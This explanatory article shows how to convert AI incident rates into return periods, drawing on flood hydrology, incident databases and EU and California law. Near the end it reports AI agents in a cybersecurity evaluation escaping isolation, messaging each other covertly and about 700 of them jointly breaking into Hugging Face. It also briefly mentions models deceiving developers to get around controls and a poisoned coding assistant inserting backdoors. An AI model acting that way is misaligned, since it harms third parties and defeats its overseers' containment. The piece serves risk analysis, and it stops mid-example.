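# Converting AI incident rates into return periods for the worst incident of a year

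## What an incident rate and a return period each say

A return period measures how rare events of a given size are. Hydrologists use return periods for floods, meteorologists for heavy rain, and insurers for losses. A "100-year flood" is one so large that the river has a 1% chance of matching or exceeding it in any one year. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the length of time over which they were counted.

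An incident rate is the number of serious AI incidents in a given period, such as four a year. An insurer that fears a single ruinous loss needs a return period, which tells it whether a $1bn incident is, for instance, a one-in-10-year or a one-in-60-year event. A rate of four serious incidents a year and a return period of 60 years for a $1bn incident can both be correct for the same run of incidents, because a $12m incident and a $2bn incident count equally toward the rate, while the return period depends only on how often a year contains a very large one. Converting the rate into a return period also requires knowing how harm varies from incident to incident and how the incidents are distributed over time.

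### Where return periods come from, and who wants them for AI

Most of the method comes from flood engineering. In the 1960s the US government based its National Flood Insurance Program on the flood with a 1% annual chance, as a compromise between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. Insurers later built catastrophe models around the same idea. Verisk's *About Catastrophe Modeling* describes how a model estimates the damage to each property from the hazard's intensity there and the building's vulnerability, then applies the policy terms to get the insured loss. Verisk, which sells such models, estimates the world's insured catastrophe losses at $171bn in an average year and $477bn at the 100-year return period (*Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*). Both figures are totals for all of a year's events, not losses from the worst event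 alone.

A group of insurers, brokers and researchers now wants comparable modelling for AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, urge reinsurers (which insure insurers) to develop or commission AI catastrophe scenarios, and call on Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the Council of Lloyd's and the US Federal Insurance Office to commission or prompt such work. They worry partly about concentration, since three providers of foundation models account for over 80% of deployments. They also report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that neither price nor mention it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, extend the case to governments, which may end up paying for large losses, and to AI firms, which need to know their own exposure.

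*Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, from the reinsurer Gen Re, describes an insurer with 10,000 cyber policyholders, about 2% of whom suffer a contained incident each year. Those 200 claims average $250,000 each, or $50m in total, and the insurer can set a premium from its own records. Now suppose that 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and that someone poisons its underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event, and the rate of 200 claims a year, however well measured, doesn't help the insurer work out how rare that loss is.

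As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a return-period curve for AI harms, though reinsurers may well keep private ones. The nearest public work does not include one. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a framework by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the cyber-risk modelling firm CyberCube, sorts possible AI losses into six families of event but gives no frequencies for them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses scenarios to set the size of losses because systematic claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist. It uses outside loss records only to check the scale of those losses, not to estimate how often incidents happen. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) likewise concludes that modellers of AI catastrophes that hit many customers at once will have to borrow from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and botched model releases.

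### A constructed example

With no real curve to work from, an invented one has to do. Suppose that, on average, four AI incidents a year each cause more than $10m of harm. Suppose also that the excess, meaning the harm beyond the first $10m, follows a generalised Pareto distribution. Statisticians use this family of curves for the amounts by which events overshoot a high threshold. It has two settings here: a scale of $10m, which fixes the general size of the excesses, and a shape of 0.8, which fixes how slowly the very large ones thin out. The chance that an incident already above $10m also exceeds x million dollars is then

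P(harm > x) = (1 + 0.8 × (x − 10) / 10)^(−1/0.8).

Half of the incidents are below about $19m. Roughly one in 14 exceeds $100m, and one in 240 exceeds $1bn. The mean is $60m, about three times the median, because a few very large incidents raise it.

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the rate of four, the scale and the shape. None of them is an estimate of the harm that AI systems do.

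Carpenter and colleagues start from the same two-part structure, which actuaries call a compound Poisson process, with one random quantity for the number of events and another for the loss from each. They point out that even this simple model requires an analyst to know something about what could go wrong before writing down the distribution of losses, and for frontier AI many of the possible events may be ones no one has imagined yet. The constructed example avoids this problem by simply assuming a distribution, but a real estimate could not.

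### The terms, with numbers

The *exceedance rate*, written λ(x), is the expected number of incidents per year whose harm exceeds x. In the example, it is 4 for $10m and 4/240, or 1/60, for $1bn. The *average recurrence interval* (ARI) is the mean time between incidents whose harm exceeds x, counting every such incident. It is three months for $10m and 60 years for $1bn.

The *annual maximum* is the harm done by the worst incident in a calendar year, and the *annual total* is the harm done by all of that year's incidents together. If a year had four incidents that did $12m, $15m, $40m and $300m of harm, its annual maximum would be $300m and its annual total would be $367m.

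The *annual exceedance probability*, p, is the probability that a year's worst incident exceeds a given size, or equivalently that at least one incident that year does. In the example, it is 1.65% for $1bn. The *return period*, T, is the average number of years until a year's worst incident exceeds that size, counting the year in which it does. If p is constant, T equals 1/p, so a probability of 1% gives a return period of 100 years. A *return level* is the size of harm that has a given return period. In the example, the 60-year return level is about $993m. Cal-Adapt's *Extreme Value Analysis* (2024), guidance from a Californian climate-data service, gives a temperature example. If a place has a 10% chance each year of exceeding 105°F, its 10-year return level is 105°F.

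| In the constructed example | Harm above $10m | Harm above $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance rate | 4 a year | 1/60 a year |
| Average recurrence interval | 0.25 years | 60 years |
| Annual exceedance probability | 98.17% | 1.65% |
| Return period | 1.02 years | 60.5 years |

The $10m column agrees with the official conversions in Australian Rainfall and Runoff's *New ARR Probability Terminology*, the national guidance for Australian engineers, which equates four exceedances a year with a probability of 98.17%, "1 in 1.02", and an ARI of 0.25 years. The two ways of counting need separate names because incidents above $10m arrive every three months on average, yet have a return period of just over a year. More incidents could not bring the return period below one year, because a year with nine incidents counts once, the same as a year with one. The difference hardly matters for rare events.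 Langbein's 1949 formula relates the two measures.

Usage in the field is less consistent than these definitions. *Floods*, a public guide from the United States Geological Survey, matches a "recurrence interval" of two years with an annual probability of 50%, so it uses the phrase to mean the return period. *ARI and AEP*, a glossary from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, matches an average recurrence interval of two years with an annual probability of 39.3%. Both figures are correct under their publishers' definitions, but a reader who takes a "two-year" event from one page and looks up its probability on the other will be off by about eleven percentage points.

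### What "100-year" means

A 100-year event has a 1% chance of happening each year, but it doesn't follow a 100-year schedule. If the years are independent, the chance of a century without one is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. Exactly one happens in 37% of centuries, and two or more happen in the remaining 26%.

Even over spans shorter than the return period, the chance of an event is larger than the term suggests. A house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, according to USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. In the constructed example, a $1bn incident has a return period of about 60 years and a 15% chance of happening within the next ten years. If one happens this year, the chance for next year remains 1.65%.

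Even specialists confuse the measures. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Why do 100 year events happen so often?* describes a storm drain with a 10% chance of overflowing in any year, and puts its chance of overflowing at 39% within five years and 63% within ten. A 10% annual chance actually compounds to 41% and 65%. The published figures are correct for a drain that overflows once every ten years on average, which has a 9.5% chance of overflowing in any single year. The error is small here but grows quickly as events become more frequent.

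The same article explains why people feel that 100-year events happen all the time. If 100 points across greater Melbourne are far enough apart for their rainfall to be independent, and each has a 1% chance of a 100-year downpour in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it. A return period therefore means little without the place or population it applies to. Similarly, if each of 100 independent companies faces a one-in-100-year AI loss, at least one will suffer such a loss in most years. "A one-in-100-year incident" thus means something very different for a single deployer than for the whole world.

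Several authorities prefer to avoid return-period wording. Australian Rainfall and Runoff discourages the term "average recurrence interval" because it confuses the public about rare events. It prefers percentages for rare events and "exceedances per year" for frequent ones. *What is the chance of an extreme event happening again next year?* (2019) attributes the confusion to "1-in-100-year" suggesting a set time between events. *Redefining Terminology of Flood Exceedance Probabilities by Basic Counting* (2016) also criticizes percentages and proposes the expected number of events per 1,000 years, which would be about 17 for the invented $1bn incident. This is the exceedance rate in a different unit, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a timetable.

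### Arrivals that follow a Poisson process

An average of four incidents a year doesn't specify when they happen. There could be one every quarter, or forty in one year and none in the next nine. The usual starting assumption is a Poisson process, in which incidents are independent and their rate is constant. Independence means that an incident in March doesn't change the probability of another in April. A constant rate means that the expected number is the same in every month of every year. Strictly, a Poisson process also requires that incidents occur one at a time.

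Under these assumptions, yearly counts still vary, with a variance equal to their mean. At an average of four incidents a year, only about 20% of years have exactly four, and one in 55 has none. About one year in nine has seven or more, so a rise from four incidents to seven is weak evidence that anything has got worse.

The gaps between incidents are just as uneven. Their mean is three months, but 28% last less than a month and 14% last more than six. Because the process is memoryless, the expected wait for the next incident is still three months even after half a year without one. Chance alone produces these clusters and lulls, though they would seem to need an explanation to someone reading the news.

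An incident rate can combine different kinds of incident. If AI-assisted frauds above $10m occur at a rate of three a year and accidents with autonomous machines at one a year, each as an independent Poisson process, together they form a Poisson process with a rate of four a year. This requires that no single event belong to both kinds. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier, 2025) uses this property for floods, some caused by snowmelt and others by rain.

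Floods on some rivers don't arrive independently at a constant rate. Dell'Aira and colleagues cite New England, where moderate floods have become more frequent, and dry regions, where floods cluster in the occasional wet year. AI incidents are likely to have both problems. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, and incidents would probably become more frequent if use grew at anything like that pace. A defect in a model that thousands of firms share could also cause several incidents within days, and those incidents would not be independent.

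## From a rate of incidents to the probability of a bad year

Converting a rate into a return period uses the chance that a year passes without an incident of a given size or larger. In a Poisson process, that chance depends only on the rate of such incidents. Subtracting it from one gives the probability of at least one such incident in a year, and dividing one by that probability gives the return period in years. Walter Langbein, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, worked out the relation for floods in 1949. Engineers have since applied it to rain, wind and waves.

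### The derivation

Start with λ, the expected number of incidents a year above some size. Cut the year into n equal slices, short enough that two incidents in one slice are very unlikely. Each slice then has a chance of about λ/n of containing an incident, and 1 − λ/n of containing none. Incidents in a Poisson process are independent, so the chance that all n slices are empty is

(1 − λ/n)^n.

As the slices get shorter, the chance of an empty year approaches exp(−λ), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λ. At a rate of four incidents a year, that chance is 0.8% with monthly slices, 1.6% with weekly slices and 1.79% with daily slices. The limit is 1.83%. The monthly figure is too low because monthly slices allow at most one incident each, which spreads the incidents too evenly over the year.

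A year that isn't empty has at least one incident above the chosen size, so the annual exceedance probability is

p = 1 − exp(−λ).

The return period counts years up to and including the first bad one. The first year always counts. The second counts only if the first wasn't bad, which has a chance of 1 − p, and the third only if neither of the first two was, which has a chance of (1 − p)². The average count is therefore

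T = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

This step needs independent years with the same p in each.

The average recurrence interval comes from the same reasoning applied to a stretch of w years instead of one. The chance of waiting longer than w years for the next incident is exp(−λw), and integrating that chance over all values of w gives a mean wait of 1/λ. Putting 1/ARI in place of λ gives

T = 1/(1 − exp(−1/ARI)),

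which hydrologists call Langbein's formula.

Langbein (1949), in *Annual Floods and the Partial-Duration Flood Series*, took a slightly different route, treating each flood in the year as a trial instead of each day. If a river has n floods a year and on average ε of them reach a given size, then each flood has a chance of ε/n of being that large. The chance that none is that large is (1 − ε/n)^n, which is close to exp(−ε) when ε is small compared with n. He gave the results as two conversion tables. Keast and Ellison (2013), in *Magnitude Frequency Analysis of Small Floods Using the Annual and Partial Series*, credit the equation itself to the hydrologist Ven Te Chow. Chow had a similar idea while studying highway drainage in Illinois, according to Chow and Langbein (1950), in *Discussion of "Annual floods and the partial duration flood series"*.

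Langbein's condition on ε matters when counts are small. If exactly four incidents above $10m happened every year, no year would be without one, but under a Poisson process with a mean of four, 1.83% of years would have none. For harm above $1bn, the two methods give probabilities within 0.01 percentage points of each other.

### Why the severity distribution drops out

The derivation uses the rate of incidents above a given size and nothing else about how large they are. To check this in the constructed example, start from all the incidents above $10m, at four a year, and let s be the share of them that exceed some larger size x. A year with k incidents has none above x with probability (1 − s)^k. Averaging over the Poisson probabilities for k gives

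Σ exp(−4) × (4^k / k!) × (1 − s)^k = exp(−4s).

This is the earlier result with a rate of 4s, so the severity distribution affects it only through s. Two analysts who both put one incident in 240 above $1bn must therefore agree on the return period for $1bn, even if one believes that no incident could exceed $2bn and the other believes that the mean loss is infinite.

Dell'Aira and colleagues think the formula applies so widely because it makes no assumptions about size. In *On reducing bias at high return levels for extreme value analysis*, for example, Wang (2023) uses the same formula for wind gusts in South Australia. The calculation does require the size of each incident to be independent of the sizes of the others and of the number of incidents that year. An analyst also still has to estimate s, which for very large losses usually means fitting a severity curve.

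### The half-year gap

The table applies the formula to five rates. Three of them belong to the constructed example, where they come from the invented severity curve.

| Incidents a year (λ) | In the constructed example | ARI, years | Annual exceedance probability | Return period, years | Return period minus ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Harm above $10m | 0.25 | 98.17% | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| 1 | | 1 | 63.2% | 1.58 | 0.58 |
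| 0.288 | Harm above $100m | 3.47 | 25.0% | 3.99 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | | 10 | 9.52% | 10.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.0167 | Harm above $1bn | 60 | 1.65% | 60.5 | 0.50 |

The last column shrinks toward half a year and never goes below it. The reason is that the two measures stop the clock at different moments. The ARI runs until the incident itself, while the return period counts whole years, so it runs until the end of the year in which the incident happens. A rare incident is about equally likely to fall at any point in its year, which leaves six months on average between the incident and 31 December. At a rate of four a year, the first incident usually comes early, and about nine months remain. Expanding the formula for large ARI gives the same answer:

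T = ARI + 1/2 + 1/(12 × ARI) − …

The return period is 58% longer than the ARI at an ARI of one year, 10% longer at five years, and less than 1% longer at 60 years. Langbein thought the difference inconsequential beyond about five years, while Ball, Babister and colleagues (2019) see little practical difference for events with an annual probability below 10% in *Fundamental Issues*, a chapter of the Australian flood guide.

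For frequent incidents, the return period also barely changes when the rate does. If the rate of incidents above $10m doubled from four to eight a year, the return period would fall from 1.02 years to 1.0003, and someone tracking only that figure would miss the doubling. Doubling the rate of incidents above $1bn would cut the return period from 60.5 years to 30.5. Ball and colleagues call annual probabilities misleading for events with more than a 50% chance a year, since a probability cannot go above 100%.

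They also warn against reading a short recurrence interval as a timetable when events are seasonal. If a river floods four times a year but only in winter, "every three months" is a poor description. Seasonality doesn't change the annual probability as long as the events follow a Poisson process with the same expected number a year. With an expected four incidents above $10m a year, 98.17% of years would have at least one, even if all the incidents came in the weeks after major model releases.

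Over any period of t years, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − exp(−λt). For harm above $100m, that chance is 13% over a six-month policy and 76% over five years. Multiplying the annual probability by five would give an impossible 125%.

Analysts can combine independent kinds of incident by adding their rates, but not by adding their return periods. If frauds above $1bn have an ARI of 80 years and accidents one of 240 years, their combined rate is 1/80 + 1/240, or 1/60 a year. Langbein's formula then gives return periods of 80.5 years for frauds, 240.5 for accidents and 60.5 for either. Dell'Aira and colleagues show that the formula still holds for such a mixture, so long as the analyst first estimates each source properly.

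### From a return period back to a rate

An analyst who has an annual probability and wants a rate can run the formula backward:

λ = −ln(1 − p), and ARI = −1/ln(1 − 1/T).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a catastrophe model estimates a 25% annual chance of an incident above $100m, the implied rate is −ln(0.75), or 0.288 a year, which is about one every three and a half years rather than one every four. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a similar correction for engineers who use its rainfall tables. Rain with a 50% annual chance has an ARI of 1.44 years instead of two, and rain with a 20% chance has an ARI of 4.48 years instead of five. For rarer rain, the Bureau ignores the difference and lists an ARI of 20 years for a 5% chance, although the formula gives 19.5.

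The backward conversion is unreliable for frequent events. A 98% annual probability implies 3.9 incidents a year and a 99% probability implies 4.6, but no realistic record is long enough to distinguish 98% from 99%. In the constructed example, there is a 69% chance that every one of 20 consecutive years has an incident above $10m. The observed share of bad years would then be 100%, and the formula would return an infinite rate, although the true rate is four a year.

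### What annual maxima leave out

A list of annual maxima holds only one number per year, so a year with one $300m incident and a year with ten of them produce the same entry. The list also omits large incidents that share a year with a larger one, but includes small ones from quiet years. If one year has incidents of $300m and $250m and the next has a single incident of $14m, the list includes the $14m incident but not the $250m one. Langbein described this as the usual objection to annual floods, since the second-largest flood of a wet year may exceed the largest floods of many other years.

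When incidents follow a Poisson process, the formula shows what share of them is missed by counting bad years. On average, λ incidents a year exceed a given size, but only a fraction p of years have at least one, so the count misses a fraction 1 − p/λ of the incidents. In the constructed example, it misses 75% of incidents above $10m, 13% of those above $100m and under 1% of those above $1bn.

Hydrologists have long known this, but many still use annual maxima for frequent floods because the records are longer and easier to get, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a threshold or decide when two peaks belong to one flood. Dell'Aira and Cancelliere (2026), in *Seventy-Five Years Underestimating Frequent Events and Other Frequently Underestimated Implications*, complain that after 75 years and more than 400 citations of Langbein's paper, many people still predict frequent events from annual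 maxima alone. Others also start from annual maxima but correct the result with his formula. Dell'Aira and colleagues report that the official US rainfall atlas applies this correction systematically, although American and Australian flood guidelines recommend counting every peak over a threshold for recurrence intervals below ten years.

*Underestimation of Frequent Floods when Using Annual Maxima for Frequency Analysis* shows, using hundreds of US watersheds with natural flow, that annual maxima understate how often floods with return periods under five years happen, sometimes severely. The bias follows a clear regional pattern. The study also derives a correction that doesn't require a list of individual peaks. The correction works less well on rivers whose floods have several different causes.

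Anyone with a list of individual AI incidents can calculate the rate directly by counting the incidents above the size of interest and dividing by the years of observation. Converting an annual probability back into a rate is needed when the records contain only each year's worst loss, or when a modeller publishes only an annual probability.

### Where real floods depart from the formula

Langbein compared his formula with data from a few rivers and found that, for a given ARI, the return period tended to be longer than he had calculated. He attributed this to floods not being fully independent, with the larger ones tending to come in groups. Grouping lengthens the return period for a given ARI because several floods in one year raise the rate but count as only one bad year.

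Keast and Ellison ran a more thorough test on 13 river gauges in north-eastern Tasmania, with records of 10 to 85 years. They made one estimate of flood frequency from the annual maxima and another from all peaks over a threshold, counting two peaks as separate floods only if they were at least 14 days apart. Then they calculated how often a flood of a given size would occur according to each estimate.

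| ARI from peaks over threshold, years | Return period by Langbein's formula | Return period from the Tasmanian annual maxima |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 5.52 | 5.71 |
| 10 | 10.51 | 8.63 |

For a 1.1-year interval, annual maxima gave a flood only a third as large as the full list of peaks did. Langbein's correction raised it to three quarters of the full-list figure. By an interval of five years, the methods no longer differed significantly. Keast and Ellison conclude that neither raw nor corrected annual maxima are good enough for intervals below five years.

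I would not put the whole gap down to the formula, though.

Keast and Ellison fitted a log-normal curve to the annual maxima and a generalised Pareto curve to the peaks. The two curves don't correspond mathematically, so some of the difference may come from the choice of curves. Three of the gauges also had only ten years of data.

Nobody has settled the cause of these departures. Earlier researchers blamed the difficulty of identifying independent floods. Keast and Ellison doubt this because their estimates for frequent floods hardly changed across four thresholds, which yielded between 1 and 2.5 floods a year. Dell'Aira and colleagues suggest over-dispersion, meaning yearly counts that vary more than Poisson counts do, and note that several of the rivers that depart from the formula are in arid country. They include Keast and Ellison's rivers among these, but Keast and Ellison describe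 a temperate marine climate with more than 1,200mm of rain a year in the highlands. Over-dispersion could still explain the departures there, but aridity seems unlikely to.

For AI losses, the departures matter most at the $10m end of the constructed example, where a firm might budget for several incidents a year. At $1bn, an error in the estimated rate will usually matter far more than whether the return period is 60 or 60.5 years.

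### Inverting the wrong rate

Putting the wrong rate into the formula causes a much larger error. Serious AI incidents, those with harm above $10m, happen four times a year, so their ARI is three months and their return period is 1.02 years. Someone who uses the same rate for catastrophes, with harm above $1bn, will also get an ARI of three months, which is too short by a factor of 240.

The remedy is to first multiply the rate by the share of incidents above the size of interest. For harm above $1bn, the rate to convert is 4 × 1/240 = 1/60 a year, which gives the return period of 60.5 years in the table.

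If the analyst converts the rate of four into a probability of 98.17% before multiplying by 1/240, the result is 0.41% a year, or a return period of about 244 years. This is wrong because it allows each year only one chance at a $1bn incident, when an average year has four. Calling the $1bn incident a "240-year event" because it is one incident in 240 is nearly the same mistake, since it counts incidents as if they were years.

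A subtler mistake is to use the rate as the probability. For harm above $100m this gives 28.8% instead of 25.0%, an error that is easy to miss, but for harm above $10m it gives an impossible 400%. Wang and Holmes (2020), in *Exceedance rate, exceedance probability, and the duality of GEV and GPD*, found the same confusion in how analysts fit curves to extremes. A rate, unlike a probability, can exceed one, and treating the two as equal distorts the fitted curve, making the estimated hazard too high or too low.

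The rate and the share must also describe the same set of incidents. Suppose that a broader invented list holds 40 AI incidents a year of any size, of which four exceed $10m. One in 2,400 incidents on that list exceeds $1bn, so the rate of incidents above $1bn is again 40 × 1/2,400, or 1/60 a year. The list's minimum incident size makes no difference if both numbers come from the same list. But an analyst who multiplies the rate of 40 from the broad list by the share of 1/240 from the incidents above $10m will estimate one incident above $1bn every six years, which is ten times the correct rate.

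## What counts as one serious AI incident

Converting a rate into a return period requires a list of incidents that supplies both the rate and the share of large losses. Existing lists of AI incidents range from about 1,500 entries to more than 54,000 because their compilers disagree about what an incident is and when two reports describe the same event. None of the compilers has settled how much harm makes an incident serious.

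### The main records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of reports that volunteers submit and editors curate. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be unlikely to have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm is a harm that something outside the system prevented. For example, an event qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

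The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of volunteers. Each day, a news service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). An incident must involve actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly have led to harm. The bank example would therefore probably be a hazard for the OECD but an incident for AIID. However, the OECD's broad list of harms includes violations of labour and intellectual property rights.

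The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify about 1,600 AIID records by risk, cause and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It is therefore not a third count, and it omits any incident that AIID misses.

AIID sets no minimum size for an incident. It counts a fake Elton John video that reportedly led an Ohio man to authorize $20,000 in charges as one incident, and a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service in mainland China as another (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It also counts near harms, which cause no loss, so an analyst who wants a rate of losses has to remove them first. The fields that AIID's editors fill in do not include the loss in dollars, so sorting the entries cannot turn the yearly count into a rate of incidents with losses above $10m, like the one in the constructed example.

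### The yearly counts

| Source of the count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, from Stanford HAI | – | 233 | 362 |
| MIT's classification of AIID, from Allianz Commercial | 179 | 307 | 453 |

The AIID figures cover only 2024 and 2025 and come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. The three numbers in the other row come second-hand from IT-Online, a news site, which summarizes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial that attributes them to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. MIT presents its own yearly counts in an interactive chart.

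The MIT figures are 32% higher for 2024 and 25% higher for 2025, even though both rows start from AIID. The most likely reason is that the MIT figures come from a later copy of the database, since AIID's editors keep adding old incidents. Atherton lists 109 entries added between February and April 2026, including sinus surgery from 2022 and a run of Bulgarian health adverts from 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years keep changing. None of these sources confirms that late additions explain the whole gap, and the two counts may also assign incidents to years differently.

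Editors add some incidents late, so the most recent year's count is initially too low. Incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025 in Stanford HAI's figures and by 48% in MIT's, and both percentages will probably change as editors find more cases. They also don't measure how much of the rise reflects wider use of AI.

The OECD monitor counts many more incidents than AIID. Stanford HAI reports that it recorded 435 in January 2026, more than AIID recorded in all of 2025. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The OECD replaced its machine-learning method with language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier entries, so a jump around that date could come from the change of method.

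### When two reports describe one event

AIID's editors attach a later article, lawsuit or regulatory response to the existing incident. If the same system causes a similar harm in a similar way on another occasion, they treat it as a distinct incident, called a "variant". They may also keep one entry for a whole campaign and separate entries for incidents within it, so an analyst who adds up every entry would count some losses twice.

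The OECD's software gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A second check compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether they belong together, so a late article doesn't always create a duplicate. Mengesha and colleagues still expect the four-day window to inflate the count, because coverage often continues for months or years. Keast and Ellison's 14-day rule for Tasmanian floods separated river peaks rather than publication dates.

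A case study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much the unit matters. They asked in how many conversations with US users a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2025, they found the following:

| Method | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 77 |
| The same entries without duplicates and general articles | 3 cases |
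| Matching entries in AIID | 12 |
| Harms described in those 12 AIID entries | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimate from chatbot usage figures | about 4 million conversations |

Two AIID entries account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. One concerns OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerns an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. The estimate of 4 million conversations is rough because it assumes that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT. But no choice of threshold could reconcile it with the count of three cases, because cases and conversations are different units.

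Grouping rules can change a count just as much. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorted 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. Its software added a report to a group only if it matched every report already there. In early trials, the software had merged chains of matching reports, so A and C were grouped together if both matched B. One group grew to more than 260,000 reports. The stricter rule seems to split incidents too finely, since it divided 351 known incidents in a test set into 476 groups. If it did so at the same rate throughout, the true number of incidents would be nearer 40,000.

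### Press coverage as a measure of size

An analyst might mistake the distribution of reports per incident in RiskNet for a severity curve. About 30% of incidents have a single report, the average is just under five, and the most heavily covered incident has 151. The upper end roughly follows a power law, in which very large values become rarer only slowly, with an exponent of 2.53. Under the usual convention, that corresponds to a shape parameter of 1/(2.53 − 1), or about 0.65, which is not far from the 0.8 in the constructed example.

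But the number of articles is what varies here. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as uneven media attention and don't relate it to money lost. A $500m loss that a company keeps quiet might generate one article or none, while an embarrassing chatbot reply that costs nobody anything could generate a hundred. Using 0.65 in the severity curve would assume that harm rises in step with coverage, and RiskNet offers no evidence of that.

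The pattern may not even describe coverage accurately for the largest groups. For each report, the software retrieved 150 candidate matches by full text and another 150 by event details. The largest group has 151 reports, which is suspiciously close to 150, so the retrieval limit may have cut off the tail.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

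- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition sets no monetary threshold, and one death is enough to meet it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a much higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

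In the constructed example, raising the threshold from $10m to California's $1bn cuts the rate from four a year to one every 60 years. That rate still excludes incidents that meet only the casualty test. If incidents with more than 50 casualties but less than $1bn in damage happened once every 120 years, the combined rate would be 1/60 + 1/120 a year, or one every 40 years. The EU definition is harder to express in dollars, because a breach of fundamental rights may involve no financial loss.

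A count of SB 53 reports would not be a count of billion-dollar losses either. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk but also some events that cause little or no damage, such as certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

Neither law is likely to produce a public count soon. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that California doesn't require public disclosure. They also think the EU definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

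The EU AI Act's risk levels mainly reflect what a system is used for, so they can't replace a measure of how severe an incident was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies 26% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as high risk under the Act and another 5% as unacceptable, but a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, can cause trivial harm.

### Why a grade from 1 to 5 is not a loss

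MIT's tracker grades the severity of each incident for several types of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from it. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a grade of 1 and only ten had a grade of 5. The paper treats the grades as ordinal, which means that 5 is worse than 4 but the scale doesn't define how much worse.

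An analyst could still put these grades through Langbein's formula. Ten incidents out of 1,498 is 0.67%, and the same share of the 453 incidents in 2025 would be about three a year, which gives a return period of 1.05 years. This return period applies to a grade rather than a sum of money. Two analysts could agree on every grade while one thinks that grade 5 starts at $100m and the other at $10bn. The top grade also has no upper limit, so losses of $20bn and $200bn would get the same grade, even though the return period of a very large loss depends on the difference between them.

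Averaging severity grades can also greatly understate the average loss. Suppose each grade stands for ten times the loss of the one below, from $10,000 at grade 1 to $100m at grade 5. Four incidents at grade 1 and one at grade 5 have an average grade of 1.8, which corresponds to a loss of under $100,000, but their average loss is about $20m.

The grades are also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers graded ten incidents for ten types of harm each. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus at least that well, but 0.31 is low and the sample was small. Errors matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few genuine cases. If graders mistakenly moved 1% of the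 1,166 grade-1 incidents to grade 5, they would add about 12 false cases to a grade-5 list of ten.

### One attack or 700

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

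The attack appears to be one incident under both AIID's definition, a specific event or traceable episode, and the OECD's, which allows for a "series of events". The OECD's software might still split it, because the attack took place on 11–13 July and METR's report came out on 26 August, so articles about the report would fall far outside the four-day window. Counting each agent's break-in as a separate failure would give 700 incidents.

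Suppose the attack did $70m of harm, a figure invented for this calculation, in a year with four other incidents of $12m, $15m, $20m and $40m.

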